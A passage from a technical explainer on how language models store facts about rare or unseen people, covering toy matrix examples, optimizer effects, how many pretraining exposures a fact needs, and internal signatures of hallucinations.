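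However, training updates every token's entry in the table the model uses to predict tokens, even if the token never appears in the data. At every position, training lowers the scores of the tokens that did not come next, which teaches the model never to produce an absent token. The argument that training stores nothing for a missing subject therefore applies to the text the model reads, not to the answers it might give.

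### Two strangers in the two-fact matrix

The small matrix from the earlier example stores Honolulu for Obama's vector $(1,0,0)$ and Florence for Dante's vector $(0,1,0)$. Suppose that training never mentioned Brenda Johnston, whose vector is $(0,0,1)$. It also never mentioned an invented Barack Johnston, whose vector is $(0.6, 0, 0.8)$ because he shares a first name with Obama and a surname with Brenda. The matrix returns

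$$W\begin{pmatrix}0\\0\\1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0\\0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W\begin{pmatrix}0.6\\0\\0.8\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.6\\0\end{pmatrix} = 0.6\,v_A$$

The layer adds nothing for Brenda Johnston. A language model could still name a city, because the rest of the model produces scores for every token. For Barack Johnston, the layer adds Obama's birthplace at 60% strength, although nothing in the training text connects him with Honolulu.

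A nonlinear function can prevent this. If a neuron has Obama's vector as its key and a threshold of 0.7, its activation is $\text{ReLU}(k_A \cdot x - 0.7)$. Obama's vector produces an activation of 0.3, and a larger value vector can scale the Honolulu output back up to full strength. Barack Johnston's dot product of 0.6 is below the threshold, so the neuron adds nothing to the output for him.

### Why the argument is only approximate

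In a real model, practically no hidden state is orthogonal to every training input. A hidden state has at most thousands of entries, while pretraining uses trillions of inputs. Once those inputs include as many linearly independent vectors as the hidden state has entries, only the zero vector is orthogonal to all of them.

The inputs to $W_{\text{out}}$ are even less likely to be exactly orthogonal. ReLU activations are never negative, so two activation vectors have a positive dot product whenever they share an active neuron. Geva and colleagues found that a typical input activated 10% to 50% of a layer's neurons. Even at 10%, two unrelated inputs to a layer with 4,096 neurons would share about 41 active neurons by chance. Anything the layer learned from one subject can therefore slightly affect its output for another.

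The optimizer also affects whether training changes the response to an orthogonal input. Adam, for years a standard choice for training language models, divides each weight's gradient by a running average of that gradient's size. Suppose the first training input is $h = (1, 0.1)$. Plain gradient descent changes each row of the matrix by a multiple of $(1, 0.1)$, which leaves the response to $x = (0.1, -1)$ unchanged because $x$ is orthogonal to $h$. Adam's first step changes both entries of a row by the same amount, which is a multiple of $(1, 1)$, and the dot product of $(1, 1)$ with $x$ is −0.9. The response to $x$ therefore changes, but this is a side effect that contains no information about $x$. If an entry is exactly zero in every training input, its weights have a gradient of zero and Adam doesn't change them either, so the two-fact matrix would still return nothing for Brenda Johnston.

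A newer optimizer, Muon, doesn't have this side effect. It splits the gradient of a whole matrix into orthogonal directions and makes them all equally large (Wang, Zhang et al., 2025, *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*). Those directions are still combinations of the training inputs, so Muon, like plain gradient descent, doesn't change the matrix's output for an input orthogonal to all the training inputs.

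A simpler argument works for any optimizer and any architecture. If two worlds had identical training text, but Brenda Johnston was born in Leeds in one and in Portland in the other, the same training run would produce the same weights in both, so the weights can't contain her birthplace. This doesn't establish how strongly the layers respond to her name. The gradient argument gives a reason to expect a weak response, but it relies on approximations, so only measurements can show whether the response is weak in practice.

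### What a familiar name still brings

The biggest complication is that an unseen subject usually has a familiar name. Suppose, as a simplification, that the hidden state at "Johnston" is a sum of three parts: $b$ from "Brenda", $j$ from "Johnston", and $p$, which belongs to this particular pair. Then

$$W(b + j + p) = Wb + Wj + Wp$$

The terms $Wb$ and $Wj$ contain what the model learned from other Brendas and Johnstons, such as a gender, a language and likely birthplaces, so only $Wp$ lacks relevant training.

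A model can answer some questions about a person correctly by guessing from the name. *E-BERT* (2019) describes BERT choosing native languages that suit people's names even when it has no factual basis for the choice. To find questions that a model could answer this way, the researchers asked BERT in which language each part of a person's name was common. If the answer matched the correct answer to the original question, they removed that question from a widely used test set. This eliminated 58% of the set's questions about native languages and 56% of those about nationality.

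Storing nothing for a subject can therefore only mean storing nothing specific to that person. The layers have no separate pathway for Brenda Johnston, so what they add at her name can be correct about her only to the extent that she resembles other people with names like hers.

### Unfamiliar inputs and average answers

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested what trained networks do with inputs unlike their training data. A common view was that they behave erratically and often give wrong answers with high confidence. Kang and colleagues found that their outputs often drift towards one fixed answer instead. It is close to the best answer that a network could give without looking at the input:

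$$f^* = \arg\min_{f} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f, y_i)$$

The $y_i$ are the correct outputs for the $N$ training examples, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the penalty. For a network that sorts inputs into classes, this constant guess gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training data. If 70% of the training images show cats and 30% show dogs, the constant guess is 70% cat and 30% dog for every image.

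They trained networks on eight datasets, seven of images and one of Amazon reviews, and tested them on data that differed from the training set. For example, they trained on photographs and tested on sketches, or trained on some users' reviews and tested on others'. To measure the difference, they trained a simple classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs. A score of 0.5 meant it couldn't distinguish them, and 1 meant it always could. As this score rose, the networks' outputs generally moved closer to the constant guess.

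When networks predicted a number together with its uncertainty, the predicted uncertainty rose on unfamiliar inputs, as expected if they were falling back on a cautious constant guess. Shrinking of the outputs towards zero, which for a classifier means nearly equal probabilities, would be a simpler explanation, but it doesn't account for this rise.

To look for the cause, Kang and colleagues examined a small network trained on handwritten digits and a larger one trained on photographs, while rotating the digits or adding noise to the photographs. In the later layers, multiplying by the weight matrix gave smaller vectors for the altered images than for normal ones, and the difference grew with the amount of rotation or noise. They also calculated the overlap ratio, the share of a representation's squared length that lies in the directions the next matrix amplifies most:

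$$r = \frac{\lVert \phi^{\top} V V^{\top} \rVert^2}{\lVert \phi \rVert^2}$$

$\phi$ is the representation, and the columns of $V$ are these directions. For a matrix that amplifies only the first two of three directions, the vector $(0.6, 0, 0.8)$ has a ratio of 0.36. The ratio fell as the images became less familiar.

When the signal from the input is weak, the output depends mainly on the network's biases, fixed numbers that each layer adds regardless of its input. Kang and colleagues set the input to a late layer to zero and found that the biases alone produced an output close to the constant guess. They saw similar effects in a larger ImageNet network, and in small networks with and without layers that rescale the representations. The comparison with and without rescaling matters for language models because they also rescale their hidden states.

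They supported this explanation with proofs about a simplified network, which has ReLU layers with no biases and sorts inputs into two classes. Training it with infinitesimally small steps favors solutions with small weights. If the network is deep and wide enough, each matrix comes close to a single outer product, which responds to only one direction. If an input's representation has almost no component in that direction at any one layer, the final output is small. They also proved that when the last layer has a bias, its value depends on the labels of the training examples closest to the boundary between the classes. The bias matches the best constant guess if those examples have the same mix of labels as the whole training set. A language model's matrices can't all be this simple if they store many facts, so the proofs show how unfamiliar inputs could lose strength but don't establish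 that this happens in an LLM.

This pattern has exceptions. When the researchers altered digits specifically to fool the network, the representations became larger and the outputs moved away from the constant guess. A network that estimated people's ages from photographs reverted to the constant guess when the pictures were blurred, but it estimated higher ages when they had scattered bright and dark pixels, perhaps because the uneven texture resembled wrinkles. An unfamiliar input can thus produce a strong response if it contains a pattern that the network has learned. Familiar names may similarly produce strong responses in language models.

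### What this predicts for Brenda Johnston

If language models behave this way, the MLP layers should add less at the end of an unseen name than at the end of "Barack Obama". The Google DeepMind team found this when it compared unknown athletes with known ones. Cheang and colleagues measured a lower overlap ratio for subjects that hardly influenced a model's false answers.

The rest of the prompt is familiar, though, so the model shouldn't just predict the most common word in English. After "was born in the city of", it should still predict a city, favoring those that often follow such words and adjusting for whatever the name suggests. "Portland" is therefore a plausible completion. The small transformer that Nichani and colleagues studied did something similar when its answers depended only on the relation. The probability should also be spread over many cities, unless the name or the prompt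 strongly favors one.

Fine-tuning can change the fallback answer. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions with four options. In one version of the training set, the correct answer to unfamiliar questions was always B or C, each half of the time. On new unfamiliar questions, the model's probabilities moved towards 50% B and 50% C. When the correct answers were spread evenly over all four options, the model gave each option nearly the same probability.

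With trivia questions, they labeled the unfamiliar training examples "I don't know", and the model gave this reply more often as new questions became less familiar. When they put the same number of "I don't know" labels on randomly chosen questions instead, the replies didn't depend on familiarity. The fallback answer evidently came from the unfamiliar examples, not from how often each answer appeared overall. In the earlier experiments without pretraining, the whole training set had determined the fallback.

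Kang and colleagues counted a question as unfamiliar if the pretrained model answered it badly, so those questions probably covered both facts the model had never seen and facts it had stored but couldn't recall. The results still suggest that a suitably fine-tuned assistant could default to saying that it doesn't know, rather than answering "Portland" for Brenda Johnston.

### A subject with only a few exposures

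A single exposure is enough to add a term to the sum. Suppose that one training sentence says Brenda Johnston was born in Florence. Before the update, her vector $(0,0,1)$ returns zero for both cities, and softmax gives each a probability of 50%. With a learning rate of 0.1, the correction is $0.1 \times (-0.5, 0.5)$, or $(-0.05, 0.05)$. Since her vector has only a third entry, this goes into the third column of the matrix:

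$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & -0.05 \\ 0 & 1 & 0.05 \end{pmatrix}$$

The probability of Florence rises to 52.5%. Ten exposures in a row would raise it to 69%. The exact numbers depend on the learning rate, but each exposure has only a small effect.

Now suppose she appears in only one training sentence, and two later sentences say Barack Johnston was born in Honolulu. Each adds a correction along his vector $(0.6, 0, 0.8)$, which overlaps with hers by 0.8. The first reduces her probability of Florence from 52.5% to 51.0%, and the second reduces it to 49.6%, so the matrix now gives Honolulu a slightly higher probability for her, even though the only sentence about her said Florence.

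Irie and colleagues note that the sum keeps every correction from training, so in this sense a layer loses nothing. The correction from Brenda Johnston's sentence is still one of the terms, but later terms outweigh it. With weight decay, the term also shrinks. At the decay rate in the earlier example, a correction made halfway through a run of half a million steps would shrink to about 8% of its original size by the end, unless similar text had renewed it.

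Some training methods try to avoid such interference by restricting new updates to directions that earlier tasks did not use. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) reports that these methods work poorly when the inputs of different tasks overlap substantially. People's names overlap heavily, and there are far more people than independent directions in a hidden state.

The size of a correction depends on the prediction error, which is why *Nested Learning* (2025) describes a linear layer as a memory of how surprising its outputs were. This helps rare subjects in two ways. A sentence about an obscure person is often surprising, so it can cause a relatively large update. Sentences the model already predicts well cause almost no update, so they do little damage to other facts.

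Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon in Associative Memory Learning*, worked out how frequency and error combine. They studied a matrix that stores facts with orthogonal vectors and predicts objects through softmax. Averaged over the training data, its gradient is

$$\nabla L = \sum_{i,j} p_j\,\big(\hat{p}_{i|j} - p_{i|j}\big)\, v_i k_j^{\top}$$

where $p_j$ is the frequency of question $j$ in the data, $k_j$ is its vector and $v_i$ is the vector of object $i$. The bracket is the difference between the model's probability for that object and its actual frequency as the answer. An unseen question has $p_j = 0$, so its terms disappear. For a rare one, they are small but not zero. Li and colleagues prove that with plain gradient descent and consistent answers, the prediction penalty on a fact eventually falls roughly as $1/(p_j t)$, where $t$ is the training time. A fact that is a thousand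 times rarer than another then needs about a thousand times as much training to reach the same penalty.

In the same model, Muon learns all the facts at nearly the same rate because it enlarges the weak directions in the gradient. Wang and colleagues also found, in an experiment on a knowledge task, that Muon learned infrequent items better than Adam, while both optimizers did well on frequent ones. According to their proofs, how evenly Adam learns depends on the vectors that represent the items. But Li and colleagues' analysis averages the gradient over all the facts at every step. In actual pretraining, a fact shown once appears in only one batch, and it adds nothing to the gradient in other batches for Muon to enlarge.

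These calculations show why a few exposures usually leave weak traces, but not how many exposures a large model needs. That number also depends on how much the subject's vector overlaps with others and on how many different sentences state the fact, and both are hard to predict from theory.

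## How often must a subject appear in pretraining before its facts are learned?

The most direct way to answer this is to invent a fact, add it to the training text a known number of times, and measure the probability the model assigns to it after each update. Chang, Park and colleagues did this in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) with OLMo, whose developers publish copies of the model saved partway through training.

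### What one exposure adds, and how fast it fades

Chang and colleagues took models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters that had already been trained on about 170 billion, 500 billion or 1.5 trillion tokens. They resumed training on the original data, inserting 120 Wikipedia-style passages that GPT-4 had generated about things that don't exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars. Forty passages appeared once, 40 appeared ten times in identical form, and 40 appeared ten times in different wordings. Repetitions came 100 training steps apart, and each step covered about 4 million tokens. To test learning, the researchers gave the model the beginning of a sentence about the passage and measured the log probability of the right ending.

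Each exposure raised this log probability within a few steps, and then it began to fall. The rise was larger in the 7-billion-parameter model than in the smaller one. It was largest for sentences taken from the passage, smaller for paraphrases, and smallest for sentences that combined several statements. The first exposure to a passage had the largest effect, and later ones had roughly equal effects. A copy trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more from an exposure than one trained on 170 billion, so new facts apparently don't get easier to learn late in pretraining.

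Each exposure in this experiment is a passage of roughly 20 sentences that repeats the same names, so it gives the model much more to learn from than one sentence about Brenda Johnston's birthplace.

To measure forgetting, Chang and colleagues calculated what share of the gain was left $t$ steps after the peak that followed the last exposure:

$$R(t) = \frac{\ell(t) - \ell_{\text{before}}}{\ell_{\text{peak}} - \ell_{\text{before}}}, \qquad R(t_2) - R(t_1) \approx -a \log_{10}\frac{t_2}{t_1}$$

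Here $\ell$ is the log probability of the right ending. For the larger model, $a$ was between 0.14 and 0.26. When $a$ is 0.25, the model loses a quarter of the gain in the first 10 steps, half by step 100, and all of it by step 10,000.

This is why a model may never learn a fact whose appearances are too far apart. Suppose, for simplicity, that every exposure adds one unit of log probability and that each unit fades separately at this rate. If the fact appears every 100 steps, what remains of about a hundred earlier exposures eventually adds up to 10.5 units just before each new one. If it appears every 1,000 steps, the total is only 0.86. If it appears every 10,000 steps, each unit is gone before the next exposure, and longer training doesn't help.

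Chang and colleagues call the longest useful gap between exposures the learnability threshold. By extending their fitted lines to zero, they estimate it at between 72 billion and 1.1 trillion tokens for the 7-billion-parameter model. In a run of 4.6 trillion tokens, like OLMo 2's, a fact would need at least 4 to 64 evenly spaced exposures for traces to accumulate at all, and the model may need many more to give the right answer.

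The estimate is also a long extrapolation. The researchers tracked forgetting for less than 7 billion tokens, and even the shortest estimated gap is about ten times longer than that, so forgetting could level off before then. They expect the real threshold to vary between kinds of facts.

The threshold also depends on batch size, the amount of text the model processes per training step. When Chang and colleagues cut the batch to a sixteenth, the estimated gap fell to between 1.7 and 8.7 billion tokens. For identical passages and the copy of the model from the middle of training, the gap shrank by a factor of about 37. A factor of 16 comes from each step covering less text, and the rest comes from faster forgetting per step.

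Rewording passages seemed to help the model retain facts, but the evidence is weak. Repeating identical passages produced larger gains than rewording them, but those gains faded faster, so both ended up at a similar level. At the middle stage of training, the decay constant for exact sentences (higher means faster fading) was 0.25 with identical passages and 0.21 with reworded ones. But with smaller batches it was 0.31 for both, and in the 1-billion-parameter model the gains from reworded passages faded slightly faster.

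### The plateau before the first facts

Even the earliest of these copies had already been trained on 170 billion tokens. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, followed small models from the start of training. They trained their standard model, which had 44 million parameters, on biographies of invented people, with six facts about each person. For each person, they reserved some sentence templates for testing, so the model couldn't score well by repeating text it had seen.

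The model quickly learned how common each answer was overall, such as how often each city appeared as a birthplace. Its predictions were then about as good as possible without information about individuals, and they didn't improve for a long time. After this plateau, it started to learn who was born where. Nichani and colleagues' small transformer went through a similar stage.

The plateau's length grew almost in proportion to the number of people. Doubling the number of people halves how often each one appears, so by the end of the plateau each person had appeared about the same number of times, whatever the population size. This fits one of the explanations Zucchet and colleagues suggest, which is that a model has to be trained on several biographies of the same person before it can detect that the facts belong to that person.

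During the plateau, attention learns to link the subject's name to the position where the model predicts the answer. Without this link, a wrong prediction of Obama's birthplace can't usefully correct the MLP weights at "Obama". Early in training, attention goes mostly to words like "born in", which are enough to predict a typical city, so the MLP layers receive hardly any useful correction at the name.

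To test this explanation, Zucchet and colleagues saved a model's attention patterns at different points in training, then trained new models from scratch that had to use them. A new model using patterns from after the plateau had no plateau. Using patterns from very early in training made learning slower than using those of an untrained model. This is good evidence that attention was delaying learning, at least in small models trained only on biographies.

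In a large corpus, text about famous subjects will probably have trained these connections already, so learning about a rare subject shouldn't be delayed while they form. Zucchet and colleagues found a similar benefit when they made some people more common than others, with the $i$-th person appearing in proportion to $i^{-\alpha}$. With 64,000 people and $\alpha = 0.7$, the most common person appears about 2,300 times as often as the rarest. Values of $\alpha$ between 0.6 and 0.8 gave the shortest plateaus, but the model then learned the rarest people more slowly. The best results came from training on a small group first and then on everyone equally.

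When the model began to learn facts about individuals, it also began to give too much probability to particular wrong answers about people it had never seen, though it was less confident about them than about people in its training data. Its predictions for unseen people should instead have returned to the overall distribution of answers, according to the argument from unfamiliar inputs. But these people's names were made from the same common parts as everyone else's, so their vectors may have overlapped with those of known people, as Barack Johnston's did with Obama's.

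### Why thousands of exposures can still fail

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed biographies of invented people with ordinary web text and varied the biographies' share of the training data. They trained a 70-million-parameter model on 320,000 biographies and a 410-million-parameter model on 1.28 million. They counted a fact as learned if the model completed a sentence about it exactly.

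| Model | Biographies' share of text | Exposures per biography | Facts recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 20% | about 3,000 | almost none |
| 70 million | just over 30% | just over 300 | starts to rise |
| 410 million | 20% | about 200 | almost none |
| 410 million | 40% | about 100 | 80% |

The number of exposures alone doesn't determine whether a model learns a fact. In the larger model, 100 exposures were enough when biographies made up 40% of the text, but 200 were not enough at 20%. (The exposure counts for the larger shares can be calculated from the length of the training run and the size of the dataset.)

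Longer training didn't remove this threshold. As the biographies' share fell, the number of steps the 70-million-parameter model needed to reach a given accuracy grew in inverse proportion to the share until it reached 40%, and much faster below that. Gu and colleagues found similar thresholds in models with 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters.

Lack of capacity can't be the whole explanation. By Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate of 2 bits per parameter, the smaller model could hold about 140 million bits, while 320,000 biographies of about 48 bits each need only 15 million. Gu and colleagues argue that a fully trained model uses its capacity for whatever reduces its average prediction penalty most per bit. On this account, it learns a biography only if doing so reduces the penalty more than using the same capacity to predict web text slightly better.

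A simplified calculation shows where the threshold comes from. Suppose that a fact accounts for a fraction $p$ of all predictions, so that one bit of capacity spent on it reduces the average penalty by $p$ bits. Suppose also that the penalty on web text falls with the capacity $M$ spent on it like $A M^{-\alpha}$. One more bit then reduces that penalty by about $\alpha A M^{-\alpha-1}$, and the fact is worth storing only if

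$$p > \alpha A\, M^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

If $\alpha$ were 0.3, a model with ten times the capacity could learn facts that are about 20 times rarer. Gu and colleagues found that the threshold did fall as a power law in model size, both for their biographies and for real facts from Wikipedia.

The argument also suggests that deleting some of the biographies at random could help. If the total amount of biographical text stays the same, each remaining person appears more often and can cross the threshold. In tests, models did memorize significantly more people this way.

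Chang and colleagues describe the limit as a maximum gap between exposures, and Gu and colleagues as a minimum frequency. For facts spread evenly through the text, these are equivalent, since frequency is one over the gap. The explanations may also be compatible, because forgetting could be how training frees capacity for more frequent text. Li and colleagues found no minimum frequency in their analysis of gradient descent, because they assumed as many dimensions as facts, which left enough capacity for every fact.

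The jumps in the mixing experiments are sharp partly because every biography appeared equally often, so they all crossed the threshold at about the same point. Real facts have very different frequencies, so as models grow, they should learn a few more at a time, and accuracy should rise gradually.

### The first measurements on real facts

The best-known evidence about real facts comes from Kandpal and colleagues, who in 2022 compared accuracy on quiz questions with the number of documents that mention both the subject and the answer. To count these documents, they ran name-identifying software on 2.1 terabytes of text and on the questions and answers.

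The largest model tested with a public training corpus was BLOOM, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters. Its accuracy rose from 25% on questions with about 10 matching documents to over 55% on those with about 10,000. Larger models were more accurate, but the accuracy of every model depended strongly on the number of matching documents.

Counting documents that mentioned only the subject or only the answer predicted accuracy less well than counting documents that mentioned both. When the subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, these simpler counts no longer predicted accuracy. A particular fact about a fairly well-known person can still be rare, and whether a model learns it depends mainly on how often the fact itself appears.

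To check whether rare questions are simply harder, Kandpal and colleagues had people answer questions with the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant pretraining documents, so the rare questions are unlikely to be confusing or badly written. But because people had the text, this is little evidence of how hard the questions are to answer from memory.

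Stronger evidence came from retraining. Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on a public web corpus. They then chose 100 questions from each range of document counts, deleted every document matching those questions (about 30% of the corpus), and trained a second model on the rest. The second model was much less accurate on questions that had originally had many matching documents, so those documents were evidently a cause of the first model's success. Both models did badly on questions with few matching documents, so the experiment can't show how much the first few exposures contribute.

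*When Not to Trust Language Models* instead sorted its PopQA questions by the popularity of their subjects, measured by page views. GPT-3 answered 35% of all the questions correctly, and GPT-Neo, an open model with 20 billion parameters, answered 25%. On the 4,000 questions with the least popular subjects, a 6-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model scored 15%, the 20-billion-parameter one 16%, and GPT-3 19%. Larger size helped mainly with popular subjects. Some of the correct answers about unpopular subjects were probably guesses, and some subjects with few page views may still have appeared fairly often in the training text.

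In 2022, both results made it seem unlikely that larger models would learn rare facts. Kandpal and colleagues extended the BLOOM trend and estimated that a model would need about a quadrillion parameters, more than 5,000 times as many as the largest BLOOM model, to achieve good accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. But their estimate changed only the size of the model, and training sets have grown too. Developers at the time trained models on hundreds of billions of tokens, while OLMo 2 was trained on 4.6 trillion, so a fact that makes up the same share of the text now appears around ten times as often in a training run.

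### How newer models perform

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) tested 38 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They asked each model for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from climate change to preventing school dropout in rural areas. An automated service checked whether the references existed and had correct details, and another language model judged their relevance. These checks gave each model a quality score between 0 and 1 for every topic.

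For 16 models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, the researchers fitted the formula

$$\text{quality} = \sigma(1.48 \log_{10} P + 0.46 \log_{10} S - 5.19)$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters in billions, $S$ is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly literature, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is an S-shaped curve (a sigmoid) that rises from 0 to 1. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the formula predicts a quality of 0.25 on a topic with 1,000 works and 0.57 on one with a million. A model with 405 billion parameters would score 0.51 on the smaller topic.

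Model size and topic size together explain 60% of the variation in quality, and model size alone explains 42%. Within model families the figure rises to 74–94%, but each fit uses only three to six models, and a line through three points often fits well by chance.

Smith and colleagues interpret the curve as a signal-to-noise ratio. The noise is the cross-talk that caused errors in the small matrix with Obama, Dante and Machiavelli, and it is weaker in larger models because vectors with more dimensions overlap less. More frequent facts have a stronger signal. A model recalls a fact when the signal is clearly stronger than the noise. Size and frequency multiply in this ratio, so their logarithms add in the formula. However, they chose the S-shaped curve for convenience and did not derive it, so a good fit is only weak evidence for the explanation.

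The larger problem is that $S$ measures how much scholars have written about a topic, not how often a model saw any particular reference. A topic with more papers has more mentions of its classic works, but also more facts to learn. A larger topic may also make the test easier, because a model can answer with the ten climate papers it recalls best out of over a million, while the catalogue has only 32 works on rural dropout prevention. In the fitted formula, multiplying the parameters by ten has about the same effect as multiplying the number of works by 1,650, but we can't infer from this how model size trades off against actual exposures.

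A more specific test compared the citation counts of papers that models recalled correctly. The median was 2,419 citations for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and 806 for the version with 405 billion. If citations roughly track how often a paper appears in training text, larger models learn rarer facts. The smallest models often repeated themselves. For example, eight of nine political science references from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model were the same book with different years.

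The newest models are much better overall but still uneven. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest average quality, at 0.85, but it scored 0.90 on climate change and only 0.43 on rural dropout prevention. Smith and colleagues estimate that reaching 0.90 on rural dropout prevention would take about 50 trillion parameters, though the rounded coefficients in their formula give closer to 33 trillion. Both figures are extrapolations far beyond the models used to fit the formula, as was the 2022 estimate of a quadrillion. The tasks also differ too much to compare the 2022 estimate directly with the newer one.

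One of the researchers co-founded the company that checks the references. The other four ran the validation without using his ratings, and the human reviewers found no invented reference that the service had accepted as real.

### A curve instead of a single threshold

The number of exposures needed to learn a fact depends on model size, competing text and the gaps between exposures. When these conditions are fixed, there can be a fairly sharp threshold, as in the mixing experiments. Across real facts of many different frequencies, Kandpal and colleagues and Smith and colleagues found a gradual curve.

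The evidence is clearest for model size and competing text, since Gu and colleagues varied both directly. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, junk text also impaired learning far more for facts with 100 exposures than for facts with 1,000. The effect of spacing follows from measured forgetting, but the longest useful gap between exposures is still an extrapolation. Varied wording probably affects whether a model can use a fact in new sentences more than how long the fact lasts. Zucchet and colleagues found that their models needed some variety, especially shuffled sentence order, to learn facts that carried over to new wordings.

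The optimizer may also affect how often a subject must appear before a model learns its facts. Chang and colleagues and Zucchet and colleagues used a version of Adam, but in theory Muon learns rare and common facts more evenly. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of research on rare knowledge, says that tokenizers tend to split rare names into more pieces, which makes them harder to represent consistently.

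A fact stated once in trillions of tokens will probably have little measurable effect on a model with several billion parameters by the end of training, unless it appears late. About ten exposures may be enough for some facts, but BLOOM's 25% accuracy at about that number includes correct guesses, and many of the matching documents didn't state the fact. These quiz results may also underestimate what the weights contain, because a model can encode a rare fact and still fail to recall it when asked. Chang and colleagues' test comes closer to measuring what a model has encoded, since many of the test sentences were copied word for word from the training passages.

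## What do rare and unseen subjects look like inside the model?

If a model has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston, its layers should add less at her name than at Obama's, and her name should influence the answer less. Cheang and colleagues tested this on two open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, with 12,293 questions about a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth, such as "The name of the father of Barack Obama is". They took the people and the correct answers from Wikidata. They left out relations that a model can often guess from a name, such as citizenship, so most of the models' correct answers probably come from stored facts.

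LLaMA answered 29% of the questions correctly and Mistral 27%. Cheang and colleagues then sorted the false answers by how much they depended on the subject.

### Sorting false answers by their dependence on the subject

For each question, they ran the model a second time and blocked attention from the last token of the prompt to the person's name. If the model's predictions hardly changed, the name had little effect on the answer.

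They measured the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If $P$ contains the probabilities of all possible next tokens in the normal run, $Q$ contains those in the blocked run, and $M$ is the average of the two, then

$$\text{JS}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \log_2 \frac{P_i}{M_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \log_2 \frac{Q_i}{M_i}$$

The divergence is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 if they have no token in common. Suppose a model has only two possible answers, Chicago and Portland. For Obama, it gives Chicago a probability of 0.9 normally and 0.1 when it can't use his name, a divergence of 0.53. For Brenda Johnston, the probability of Chicago goes from 0.5 to 0.4, a divergence of 0.007.

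The cutoff is the average divergence for the questions the model answered correctly. A false answer with a divergence above the cutoff is an associated hallucination, and any other false answer is an unassociated one. LLaMA gave 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated false answers, and Mistral's numbers were similar.

The cutoff is fairly strict. It is the average for correct answers, so some of those must fall below it, and a false answer can depend on the subject about as much as many correct ones do and still count as unassociated. The divergence also depends on how confident the model is. If the model spreads its probability over hundreds of first names in both runs, the divergence may stay small even though the subject's name made some of them more likely. But a Japanese-sounding name can make Japanese first names much more likely for the father. Blocking the name would remove this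 effect, so the answer could count as associated even if the model has stored nothing about the person. The two labels therefore describe how the model arrived at an answer and are only indirect evidence of what its weights contain.

### Smaller hidden states and less popular people

Cheang and colleagues next compared the length, or norm, of the hidden states at the subject's name. In LLaMA, the norms for associated hallucinations were close to those for correct answers at every layer. The norms for unassociated hallucinations were smaller at nearly every layer, by about 5% in layers 10 to 15. In Mistral, the gap was clearest in the earlier layers.

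A 5% gap in length could result from a much larger difference in what the layers add. Suppose a hidden state has length 1 and includes a part of length 0.31 that is specific to the subject and orthogonal to the rest. Without that part, its length would be $\sqrt{1 - 0.31^2}$, or about 0.95. The measured gap is therefore compatible with losing a part almost a third as long as the hidden state.

The gap in norms between rare and frequent subjects could also have less interesting explanations. The researchers averaged the norm over all the tokens in a name, and tokenizers tend to split rare names into more tokens, so part of the gap may come from this splitting. They expected frequent subjects to have larger norms partly because of Kang and colleagues' work on unfamiliar inputs, but those experiments used images and product reviews, not people's names in a language model.

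They divided the people into three groups by monthly Wikipedia page views to see which subjects produced which kind of answer. LLaMA's answers for the lowest and highest groups were as follows.

| Page views | Correct | Associated hallucination | Unassociated hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest group | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Highest group | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Page views hardly distinguish one obscure person from another, but they should be able to separate groups this broad. The table is therefore decent evidence that the names of little-known people usually have little effect on LLaMA's false answers. However, a third of the answers about the most popular people were also unassociated. The model has surely learned something about most of these people, but the training text may rarely have mentioned their mothers. An unassociated hallucination alone is therefore weak evidence that the subject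 was rare or unseen.

Cheang and colleagues also corrupted the hidden states at the name, one layer at a time. This changed the model's predictions similarly for correct answers and associated hallucinations, and considerably less for unassociated hallucinations. They acknowledge that their sorting method practically guaranteed the corresponding result for attention, so this evidence is more useful.

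Another difference appeared at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. In the early layers, hidden states there were very similar across questions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9 (1 means two vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are orthogonal). By layer 25, the similarity had fallen to about 0.2 among questions with correct answers and among those with associated hallucinations, but only to about 0.5 among those with unassociated hallucinations. Information about the subject seems to make these hidden states differ, and without much of it they stay close to what the prompt's shared wording produces.

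In the unassociated cases, the model also spread its probability over more answers. We would expect this if unfamiliar inputs make a model fall back on answers that are typical for the question. But part of the difference probably comes from the sorting, because the divergence tends to be low when the model spreads its probability over many answers in both runs.

### What the overlap ratio shows about the weights

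The norms and interventions concern hidden states. To connect them to the MLP weights, Cheang and colleagues took the overlap ratio that Kang and colleagues had used on image networks and applied it to an MLP layer's second matrix, $W_{\text{down}}$ (the earlier $W_{\text{out}}$):

$$r(x) = \frac{\lVert x^{\top} V_{\text{top}} V_{\text{top}}^{\top} \rVert^2}{\lVert x \rVert^2}$$

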